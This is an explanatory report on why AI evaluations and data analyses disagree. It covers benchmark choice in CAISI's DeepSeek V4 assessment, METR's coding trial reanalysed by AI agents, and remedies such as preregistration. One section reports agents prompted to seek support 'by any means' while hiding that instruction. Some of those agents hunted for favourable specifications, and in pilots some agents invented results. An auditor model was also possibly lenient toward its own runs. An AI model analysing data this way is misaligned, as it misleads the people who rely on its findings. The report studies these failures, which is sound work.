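| Maths | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
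| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 94 | 96 | 92 |

An evaluator could average these results in several ways:

| Tests and weights | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tests equally | 76.9 | 72.1 | Opus, by about 5 |
| All five domains equally | 70.7 | 63.1 | Opus, by about 8 |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 81.3 | 79.9 | Opus, by just over 1 |
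| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond as well | 87.2 | 87.8 | DeepSeek, by under 1 |
| The same six tests, with three domains equally | 84.7 | 84.1 | Opus, by under 1 |

V4 did worst on CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. Weighting by domain helps Opus because the first two are each the only test in their domain, so each counts for a fifth of the total instead of a ninth, while each maths test falls to a fifteenth.

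DeepSeek's lead on six tests is effectively a tie. CAISI later published margins of error for V4, which give its six-test average a standard error of about 0.9 points, more than the lead itself. Dropping the three tests also makes the models harder to tell apart. Both scored at least 90% on four of the remaining six, which left little room for a gap between them. An evaluator who wants to distinguish strong models has good reason to add harder tests.

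The cyber result deserves less confidence than its weight suggests, though. It makes up a fifth of the five-domain average but comes from a single benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the overall score of 32%.

Developers also choose which tests to use, and they have a stronger incentive than auditors to pick ones that favour their own models. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot AI, published in July 2026. Artificial Analysis, however, ranked Kimi K3 below GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI said it had avoided choosing benchmarks based on results by committing to its suite in advance.

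Like preregistration, that commitment prevents cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the suite is a fair sample of what people want from AI. The suite had also changed since November 2025, when CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, without using any of the three tests on which V4 later did worst. Models were increasingly getting high scores on the older tests, so replacing some of them made sense, but a trend line that spans such a change needs more explanation than CAISI gave. A public, dated list of the tests would have let outsiders confirm when CAISI made the commitment.

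### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Two of the three tests were not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its ARC-AGI-2 set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

Keeping a test secret guards against contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Even without cheating, a developer can also tune a model to a well-known public test until its score no longer reflects how it handles unfamiliar work. V4 trailed Opus by five percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults, but by 16 points on PortBench. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar discrepancy. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but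 GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The results of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, weaken this pattern as evidence of contamination. It scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. CAISI's results don't establish whether this or tuning explains V4's scores. Finding out would require comparing new and old questions of the same type and difficulty.

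Because PortBench is secret, outsiders can't check its tasks or scoring for faults. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Readers can put that discrepancy in context because other organisations run the same test, but they have no second set of PortBench scores to compare.

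CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. But GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions, so this check couldn't reveal a problem with the agent software CAISI used for PortBench.

Readers also have to trust whoever runs a private test. The Decoder remarked that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The centre has since been renamed, and its duties, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". DeepSeek has a product to promote. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but they are reasons to want tests that a third party can inspect. An evaluator could let an outside auditor read the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or publish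 each set of tasks after replacing it.

### What later tests found

The closest thing to an independent check came in July with UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered only hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. V4 did worse in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking even when new.

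UK AISI gave the network result less weight because it had fewer such simulations than short tasks. Based on its findings, DeepSeek's range looks right for short, well-defined problems, while CAISI's figure of eight months is plausible for long tasks that the model must plan and carry out alone.

UK AISI's evidence suggests that the gap was not widening. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025, but that V4 and GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months. The finding covers one domain, and UK AISI cautioned that it did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

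CAISI's July report shows how coarse a lag measured in months can be. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but had earlier matched V4 with GPT-5. Yet on the eight tests run on both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 averaged 76.8% and V4 75.3%. Because there are a limited number of earlier releases to match, a small difference in performance can change the estimated lag by months. By July, CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its published table and added ExploitBench, the test it later used for Kimi K3.

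In May CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method "in the near future", and the July report supplied part of it. CAISI fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models, starting with OpenAI's o1, and draws a 95% confidence band around it. Readers can now check whether the chart establishes that the gap is widening. It doesn't if a Chinese line parallel to the American one would stay within the band.

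By early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI's publications still had no separate methods paper. In February, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) had recommended statistical models that are explicit enough to show how hard each test item is. CAISI's reports give the formula, but not the fitted difficulties or the task-by-task results, so outsiders can't rerun the fit with other weights. The reports also don't explain how CAISI combined PortBench, which awards partial credit, with a formula that assumes a model either solves a task or fails it.

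### A new index and a larger gap

Through the summer and early autumn, several reports described a shrinking gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

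Later that month Artificial Analysis replaced its index with version 5, which immediately changed the results. The new version gives 60% of its weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex agent tasks, two categories that can overlap, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). By early December the best Chinese model scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65.

Huxiu compared that 18-point gap with a 4-point gap in January, but the January figure comes from an older version of the index, and scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* page gave that model 60 points on version 4.1.1, while its successor, GLM-5.4, scored 42 on version 5. The lower score reflects the change of index, not a decline in Z.ai's model. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, also pointed out that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old index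 but fell sharply on the new one. He still thought the change was reasonable, because long coding jobs and hard scientific problems are more important than factual questions for judging today's models.

The comparison within version 5 is sounder because the set of tests was fixed. In a little over a month, the gap grew from 12 points to 18, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. But several American models came out during that period, and the gap will usually be larger just after American releases than just after Chinese ones. The lag recorded by Epoch AI has ranged from four to 14 months.

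An 18-point gap also doesn't show how many months behind Chinese models now are. To work that out, Artificial Analysis would have to run older American models on version 5 and find the release date of the earliest one that scores at least 47.

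## AI agents reanalyse a trial of AI coding tools

Unlike CAISI, which did not release its task-by-task results, METR published the data from its 2025 trial of AI coding tools. Other researchers had AI agents analyse the data hundreds of times, and the agents reached conflicting conclusions. The researchers could also shift those conclusions by changing the prompt.

### METR's trial and what followed

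*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

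Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Even this simple design left METR with a choice about how to analyse the results. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%. But the programmers had predicted before the coin toss how long each task would take, and by those predictions the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. METR's regression adjusted for this and gave a slowdown of 19%.

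The result applies to experts working on mature code with tools from early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the original trial, and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

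METR considers the new estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

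METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. They reported that AI increased their speed by a median factor of 3, but the value of their work by a median factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the programmers in the trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The 2025 trial is now a poor guide to what AI tools can do, but its data are still useful for testing how analysts work.

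### Thousands of analyses and five prompts

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three datasets: METR's trial, the red-card data and a long-running survey of American voters. The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Each agent received a hypothesis and an estimand, then cleaned the data, chose a method, wrote the code and decided whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. There were 4,946 runs in all.

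Some red-card teams had disagreed because they were estimating different quantities. A fixed estimand is meant to prevent this, but the agents' results still varied widely. With the voter survey data, they tested whether people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their political label. Even among the runs that passed a validity check, some estimates were positive and others negative. The agents adjusted for different numbers of covariates, used different kinds of regression and combined the election years in different ways. With the METR data, they differed in how they modelled variation between developers, how they handled zeros and what they adjusted for.

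The estimand may have been less precisely defined than it seemed. For the voter survey, it was a regression coefficient, but this did not specify which election years to cover. Agents that combined the years differently may therefore have been estimating different quantities.

Bertran and colleagues wrote five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one added that the hypothesis was probably false, and one said it was true and that the user needed the result for a manuscript. The other two told the agent to search for the strongest possible support by trying many models, preferring favourable tests and presenting exclusions as routine quality control. The more extreme version told the agent to use any means and to keep the instruction out of its report, but still prohibited making up data.

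The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most extreme prompt than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 points on the METR data. The sceptical and enthusiastic prompts produced only modestly different results, so an opinion in the prompt mattered much less than an instruction to search for support.

It is unclear what "support" meant for the METR data. Bertran and colleagues say they reversed the hypothesis relative to the original study, but the version they print is about whether AI increases completion time, which is what METR found. They may have meant the reverse of what METR's programmers had expected. The verdict depended heavily on the prompt, whichever hypothesis the agents tested. If they were testing whether AI saves time, the prompt often led them to contradict METR's finding. If they were testing whether AI increases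 completion time, the sceptical prompt often led them to reject it.

The agents also seem to have analysed a different outcome from METR's. Their outcome is described as initial implementation time in the chart of their results, whereas METR's 19% figure also included the time programmers spent revising their code after other developers reviewed it.

### What the AI auditor caught and missed

Another AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run and judged whether the analysis was valid. In pilot runs, some agents had invented results or repeated published findings from memory without analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. The table shows the percentage it rejected.

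| Analyst model | Sceptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic | Told to seek support | Told to seek support by any means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor often caught agents that had searched through many analyses or overstated their findings. Its screening reduced the prompt's effect on the verdicts but did not eliminate it. More than 40% of the runs in which the agent was told to find support still passed.

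Sonnet audited its own runs as well as those of the other models, and it rejected far fewer Sonnet runs under the first three prompts. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, and the auditor did reject many of its runs under the last two prompts. Separating quality from favouritism would require comparing the auditor's decisions with those of human reviewers. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that how best to evaluate AI auditors is an open question.

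The auditor also did not reliably catch elementary mistakes. In just under 1% of analyses, an agent got the direction wrong, for example by reporting support for a hypothesis when its estimate pointed the other way. Bertran and colleagues corrected these verdicts with a simple program that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

### Do agents built on the same model count as independent?

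Agents can produce different results even when the prompt stays the same. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse reappointments to government posts in a Canadian province. They ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature ten times. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but the estimated slopes varied in size and sign, and a few runs could have led to a different conclusion. Setting the temperature to zero did not guarantee identical results.

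Most of the differences arose before the statistical analysis. Some agents left out files or read the years differently, and others differed in how they sorted tied records or treated missing organisation names. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two companies.

The second part of that advice matters because repeated runs of one model tend to choose the same methods. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet 4.6 agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well past price changes predict later ones. Every Opus 4.6 agent used the variance ratio instead.

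When Gao and Xiao asked whether trading volume had changed, Claude agents that measured volume in dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found a median fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers. Sixty of the 150 Claude agents used shares, compared with 34 of the 35 OpenAI agents that Gao and Xiao later gave the same task. A reader who saw only the OpenAI results might have taken them as 34 independent confirmations, when they mostly reflected a shared preference for one meaning of "volume".

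Using a second company's models does not remove every shared habit. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had GPT-5.2 agents test the six hypotheses that 164 human finance teams had tested on European futures data. For the hypothesis on market efficiency, all the agents fitted a trend line, compared with 36% of the human analyses. No agent calculated relative changes from one period to the next, but 58% of the human analyses did. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents also fitted trend lines, although the agents' instructions may have encouraged this.

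Huang and colleagues concluded that the agents' estimates were less spread out than the human ones. This was true for all six hypotheses when the researchers reduced each analysis to a standard list of choices and recalculated the result. But in the estimates as originally reported, the middle half of the agents' estimates covered a narrower range than the middle half of the human ones on only three hypotheses, with equal widths on one and a wider range for the agents on two. Some of the agents' disagreement must therefore have come from details that were not on the list.

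A narrow range of methods can exclude flawed ones. Some human teams had averaged daily percentage changes and scaled them up to a year, a combination that biases the estimate downwards and that the agents avoided.

Agents also lose what independence they have when they see each other's work. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews from other agents led 42% of the agents to change their measure, but the overall spread hardly changed. After each agent then read the five highest-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that ended up with the same type of measure. But on trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. They seem to have imitated the reports they read, as some of the human finance teams may have done.

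Agents built on the same model are therefore independent only in a limited sense. Repeated, separate runs can show how much the model's answers vary by chance, but they can't reveal an assumption that the model makes every time.

### AI checks of published research

Agents can also test how far published findings depend on their authors' choices. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026) describes agents that reanalysed 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. The agents fully reproduced 579 findings, then looked for defensible alternatives to the original choices. They flagged 55 of these findings (9.5%) because an alternative could seriously weaken or reverse a conclusion.

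A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of the flagged cases. In two, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original choice. In one of these, the original paper had found no significant improvement in deaths from bone cancer. An agent selected patients using a different set of codes, which added 3,974 records and made the improvement significant, but also changed which disease the analysis covered. In seven other cases, the alternative only slightly qualified the paper's conclusion. The co-author did not decide on the last case.

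Ten cases are too few to estimate the share of less defensible alternatives precisely. Even if they had been a random sample, a 95% interval would run from about 3% to 56%. But none of the ten clearly overturned a finding, so a flag from these agents is better treated as a reason for expert review than as a final judgement.

Liu and colleagues used six combinations of model and method, and 41 of the 55 findings were each flagged by just one combination. They took this as a sign that different AI analysts find different problems, but it could equally mean that many of the flags were false alarms.

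Gao and Xiao's agents seemed to find much more fragility in management and finance research. In ten management papers, the share of specifications that kept the published conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. Gao and Xiao had agents run 62,409 specifications for 324 papers in a larger study, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026). On average, 68% of a paper's specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25% did so with a p-value below 0.10.

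The 25% figure does not mean that three-quarters of the findings are wrong, because some of the apparent fragility may come from the agents' data. The agents had the original data or code for only 20 papers and usually had to rebuild the data from other sources. They reproduced 42% of the original estimates. Where they failed and both sample sizes were known, their sample size differed from the original by more than 1% in 87% of cases. Among the findings they reproduced, an average of 41% of specifications still supported the claim.

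The agents also kept options they rated questionable. They rated 52% of all options valid, 27% questionable and 21% invalid, and removed only the invalid ones. A typical set of specifications varied six choices. If the remaining options for each choice were valid and questionable in the same 52:27 ratio, only about 8% of the specifications would have used only valid options.

Gao and Xiao never let an agent check its own work, and their auditing agents found many errors in the code. But all the agents in the finance study ran on two Claude models, so the checks could have missed errors that both models tend to overlook. By the end, 69 papers had at least one unresolved error that the auditing agents had classed as serious.

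### Exposing a fragile verdict or searching for a better one

Gao and Xiao's checks of the ten management papers cost a median of $56 each. At that price, an auditor could routinely test whether a verdict on a hiring tool depends on a few incomplete forms. Auditors can also use agents to show when a verdict is stable. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one red-card team and let them fill in the missing details. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details the team had left out made little difference.

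A vendor could use the same agents to search for a favourable result. Suppose a tool fails in 90% of defensible analyses. If the vendor ran 20 independent analyses, the chance that the tool would pass at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents cost about $10 each, so 20 would cost about $200. If the agents tend to make similar analytic choices, the tool might fail every analysis, but the vendor could then try another model or reword the prompt.

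Bertran and colleagues want analysts to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. That would expose an instruction to find support for a claim, but not a vendor who used a neutral prompt 20 times and published only the best result. An AI auditor that read the transcript of the published run might find nothing wrong, because the selection happened outside that run.

Critics can respond to such a search by running their own agents, but only if they have the data, as they do for METR's trial. Cheap agents would not have helped QCS while NHTSA was withholding Tesla's mileage records.

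## Matching the remedy to the cause of a disagreement

Critics who have the data can rerun an analysis with little effort, but they still have to work out why their conclusion differs from the original one. The eight cases so far involved mistakes, different definitions of the question, different defensible methods or different settings, and most involved more than one of these.

| Case | What differed | Kind of cause | What settled it, or did not |
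|---|---|---|---|
| Red-card study | Covariates, statistical models and readings of the question | Definition and method, and perhaps a mistake over players' clubs | Most analysts came to agree that there was a relationship, but not on its cause |
| COMPAS | Which rates should be equal for Black and white defendants | Definition, plus a data error that both sides missed | Algebra showed that both sets of figures could be right, but not which should count |
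| Tesla Autosteer | Which vehicles and miles to count | Mistake | The released data discredited the 40% fall, but Autosteer's effect remains unknown |
| Health-insurance models | Which groups to compare and where to test | Definition and method, including some poor practice | One team ran every combination, which exposed the spread but not the right score |
| Apple's puzzles | Whether the puzzles had solutions, and what they measured | Mistake and definition | Reruns and arithmetic settled the faults in the test, but not what it showed about reasoning |
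| Llama-3.1 405B | Answer extraction and token limits on one test, prompts on another | Mistake in arithmetic, setting in reading | Sharing code and logs closed the arithmetic gap, and the reading gap remained |
| DeepSeek V4 | Choice and weighting of tests | Definition and method | Unsettled, though later tests of hacking skill gave each side some support |
| METR's trial, reanalysed by AI agents | Prompts, AI models and data handling | Method and setting | Screening removed many flawed analyses, but the rest still conflicted |

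Whenever someone found a mistake, they had examined the records, code or rules behind a result. They could not have found it by comparing verdicts. Barenstein plotted the dates in ProPublica's file, the government institutes read transcripts, and a red-card analyst noticed how the file recorded players' clubs.

The remedy depended on whether the two sides already agreed about the question. The institutes agreed on what counted as a right answer in arithmetic, so they could settle their disagreement by correcting their scores. ProPublica and Northpointe meant different things by bias, and auditors in that position need to choose a definition as well as share their data.

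### What to agree before the test

Auditors can prevent many conflicts by writing down four things before they see any results. For the invented hiring tool, the plan might be:

- **Estimand:** the women's selection rate divided by the men's, among everyone who submitted an application.
- **Exclusions:** duplicates only. An incomplete form counts as a rejection if the tool rejected it.
- **Threshold:** the tool fails if the 95% interval lies entirely below 0.80 and passes if it lies entirely above. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.
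- **Smallest difference that matters:** 12 percentage points, which gives a ratio of 0.80 if the men's rate is 60%.

Under this plan, Ames, Boyd and Cole would all have reported an inconclusive result, because the interval ran from about 0.60 to 1.02. They could also have anticipated this, because with 100 men and 100 women, Cole's significance test would miss a gap of 12 points about 60% of the time. Cole would need about 270 of each to detect it 80% of the time.

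The three might have disagreed about the plan, with Boyd perhaps insisting on dropping incomplete forms. But they would have had that argument before anyone knew which choice favoured the tool, and they could have settled it by finding out why people left forms incomplete.

Preregistration gives such a plan a public date, so that nobody can change it later without others noticing. After their arithmetic scores diverged, the three institutes discussed preregistering future tests and agreeing on how to report negative results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The date needs to come from a system the testers don't control. Zhang and Chu committed their plan to their own version-control system before any run and labelled every later analysis as planned or exploratory, but they acknowledged that the dates were their own record. Readers therefore have to trust them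 about the dates, just as they have to trust CAISI, which did not publish its commitment to its suite of tests.

### Adding a second analyst

Two papers in the journal *Surgery* used the same dataset to test whether putting the appendix in a retrieval bag during keyhole surgery reduces infections. One found that it did and the other that it did not, after making different but reasonable choices about which patients to include, what to measure and what to adjust for. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* to argue that one extra analyst can be enough to show that a conclusion is fragile. Measuring how much results vary takes many more analysts.

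Their guidance recommends ten practices, several of which would suit an audit with little change. Whoever commissions the work should give every analyst the same question and a full description of the data, without revealing a preferred method or an expected answer. The analysts should not discuss their work until they have all submitted a first report. Each should share their code and explain how their conclusion follows from their result. The organisers should then publish every analysis that nobody has withdrawn, including those that disagree.

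Analysts who see each other's work may correct their own, but a junior analyst may also abandon a sound method because a famous colleague chose another. Aczel and colleagues suggest first showing everyone the others' methods with names and results removed. That could have reduced the imitation that probably occurred in the finance experiment.

Forty-eight experts rated the ten practices, and all ten met the preregistered standard for consensus in the first round. Aczel and colleagues note that this may be because the experts had helped to draft the practices. The experts did not agree on how many analysts a project needs or how best to judge whether an analysis is valid.

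### Declaring the settings a verdict must cover

An auditor also has to decide how far a verdict should extend beyond the exact conditions of the test. Zhang and Chu, who found that lower-precision arithmetic could turn a failure into a pass, propose an "audit stability protocol" with six steps:

1. Before scoring, the auditor lists the configurations that the verdict must cover, including the one people will use and a high-precision reference. The auditor also fixes the groups, weights and tests.
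2. For each run, the auditor checks that the computer really used the declared settings.
3. The auditor scores the same records under every configuration at least twice.
4. For each statistic, the auditor reports the lowest and highest values from all the runs, which Zhang and Chu call the stability interval.
5. If every run gives the same verdict, the auditor classes it as numerically robust. The auditor separately reports whether sampling error leaves the verdict open.
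6. If the verdict changes between configurations, the auditor either audits the one in use or narrows the list, and says which.

Across three configurations of the larger language model, the stability interval for the employment test would run from 0.0417 to 0.0567, which includes the 0.05 limit. The sampling interval also included the limit, so readers would have had two separate warnings.

Auditors could apply the same idea to prompts, token limits or scaffolds. The three institutes' reading scores for Llama ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 with different prompts. A buyer who needed a score of 80 would learn that the model qualifies with one of the three prompts, which is more useful than any single score.

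Zhang and Chu want the auditor, not the company under audit, to choose the list of configurations, because a company could leave out any configuration in which its system fails. They call this risk "contract shopping", after "execution contract", their term for a configuration. The interval covers only the listed configurations, and outsiders can't currently verify many settings of a model that a company hosts itself. Even Zhang and Chu's records are incomplete by their own definition, since none includes the version of the software library that performed the core calculations.

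### Swapping methods and data

When two verdicts already conflict, the auditors should begin by exchanging code and logs, as the institutes did. If that doesn't reveal the cause, each auditor can run the other's method on their own data.

Suppose auditors A and B each collect 500 transcripts of an AI agent at work and judge how often it leaks confidential information. A reports a failure rate of 12% and B reports 3%. Here the data are the transcripts, and the method is the set of rules for excluding and scoring them. They swap:

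| | A's method | B's method |
|---|---|---|
| A's data | 12% | 4% |
| B's data | 11% | 3% |

Changing the method moves the rate by eight points on either set of transcripts, and changing the transcripts moves it by one point with either method, so the method accounts for eight of the nine points between the two reports. The remaining point could easily be chance, since the margin of error for comparing two sets of 500 transcripts is about four points at these rates.

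If everything that B's method counts as a failure also fails under A's, the auditors disagree about only 40 of A's transcripts, which they can read in an afternoon. They might find a mistake, such as A's program misreading a date as an account number. Or they might find a difference of definition. For example, A might fail an agent that begins to send a confidential file and then stops to ask permission, while B passes it. The human reviewers and the judge models in the institutes' agent tests also differed over definitions.

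The figures won't always divide so neatly. If A's method had found a rate of only 5% in B's data, the choice of method would account for eight points on A's transcripts but two on B's. Averaging the two calculations would attribute five points to method and four to data, but it would obscure the gap between eight and two, which is the best clue to the cause. A's transcripts probably contain many examples of something that only A's method treats as a failure, and B's contain few.

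Each auditor's prompts and tools shape the transcripts a language model produces, so differences in elicitation can be hard to see in the data. To separate those differences from other causes of disagreement, the auditors have to run the model again. Singapore's and South Korea's institutes did something similar when each ran both institutes' tasks in its own environment.

Auditors may be unable to hand over real applicants' records. Aczel and colleagues describe a workaround. The data holder provides a simulated dataset, the other analyst writes code for it, and the holder runs that code on the real records. The other analyst still has to trust the holder to run it properly. A swap also can't expose an error that both methods share.

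### When opponents run the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, usually with a neutral arbiter, and agree in advance on what each side's view predicts. One of the clearest successes concerned income and happiness. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond that.

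Kahneman and Killingsworth accepted that both studies were valid, asked the psychologist Barbara Mellers to facilitate, and looked for Kahneman's plateau in Killingsworth's data. After allowing for inflation and the income bands in the newer data, they expected happiness to level off at about $100,000.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reported that happiness levelled off as income rose, but only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. For those in the middle, happiness kept rising at much the same rate, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people on high incomes gave positive answers. Their study had therefore measured unhappiness, because the answers could separate unhappy people from the rest but not the fairly happy from the very happy.

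The collaborators had thus found a pattern that explained both results. Their agreement from the start that Killingsworth's measure was the more sensitive one helped. But Deaton took no part, and Killingsworth and colleagues warn readers not to assume that he endorses the conclusions.

A much larger collaboration about consciousness ended differently. Integrated information theory links consciousness to a network's influence on itself, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory links it to the broadcasting of information across the brain, and gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the study's design before its results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023). Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions and on what would count as a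 pass or a failure.

Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that important predictions of both theories had failed. Integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while an image remained visible, but they did not. The prefrontal cortex did not show the burst of activity that the workspace theory had predicted when an image disappeared.

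Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and invited readers "to weigh the evidence themselves". The neutral researchers and the supporters of each theory wrote separate interpretations. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data.

The researchers had set pass marks for individual predictions but had not settled how to combine mixed results. For instance, the preregistered measure of connections between brain areas supported neither theory, while an exploratory measure fitted the workspace theory. Supporters could also give up a claim about where consciousness arises and keep the core of their theory. Auditors can run into both problems. Before using two tests, they should agree on what they will conclude if the system passes only one. They should also agree on whether the tests measure the ability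 they are arguing about.

Adversarial collaborations seldom convert anyone to the opposing view. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects. About a third reported that someone had changed their mind, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own. Most thought the work was harder than usual but of higher quality, and 27 would do it again. These figures are probably too favourable, because nobody from an abandoned collaboration responded.

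Arbiters seem to have been largely responsible for keeping the peace. Some paused heated meetings or moved the two sides into separate email threads, and one analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

### How metals traders settle conflicting assays

Mines and refiners routinely face a version of the auditors' problem. When a mine sends a refiner a batch of impure gold, both measure its gold content with a test called an assay. The result determines how much the refiner pays, so the mine benefits from a higher measurement and the refiner from a lower one.

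Their contracts set out what to do about it. One clause in *Weighing, Sampling and Moisture Determination*, from Law Insider's online contract library, has the parties take sealed samples from the same material and keep one for an umpire. Under Law Insider's *Exchange of Assays Sample Clauses*, they exchange results simultaneously on an agreed date, so neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's. If the results differ by less than an agreed amount, called the splitting limit, the parties settle on the average. If they differ by more, an independent umpire laboratory analyses the reserved sample. In Law Insider's *Cost of Umpire Assay*, the party whose result was further from the umpire's pays for the analysis, which discourages exaggeration. Some contracts also rotate the umpire role among several laboratories, as in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts*.

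The parties often set the limit by negotiation or habit. Murray, in *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, a presentation from the refiner Asahi, recommends checking it against the precision of the measurement:

limit = t × S × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

S is the standard deviation of repeated assays, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of repeats at the two laboratories, and t comes from a standard statistical table. With four repeats at each laboratory, the limit is about 1.7 times S.

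Murray compared material from two mines whose contracts both had a limit of 0.10%. One mine's material contained a lot of arsenic and lead, which make assays less consistent.

| Material | Lots sent to an umpire at 0.10% | Calculated limit | Expected share sent to an umpire |
|---|---|---|---|
| High arsenic and lead | 27% | 0.32% | 8% |
| Low arsenic and lead | 5% | 0.064% | 12% |

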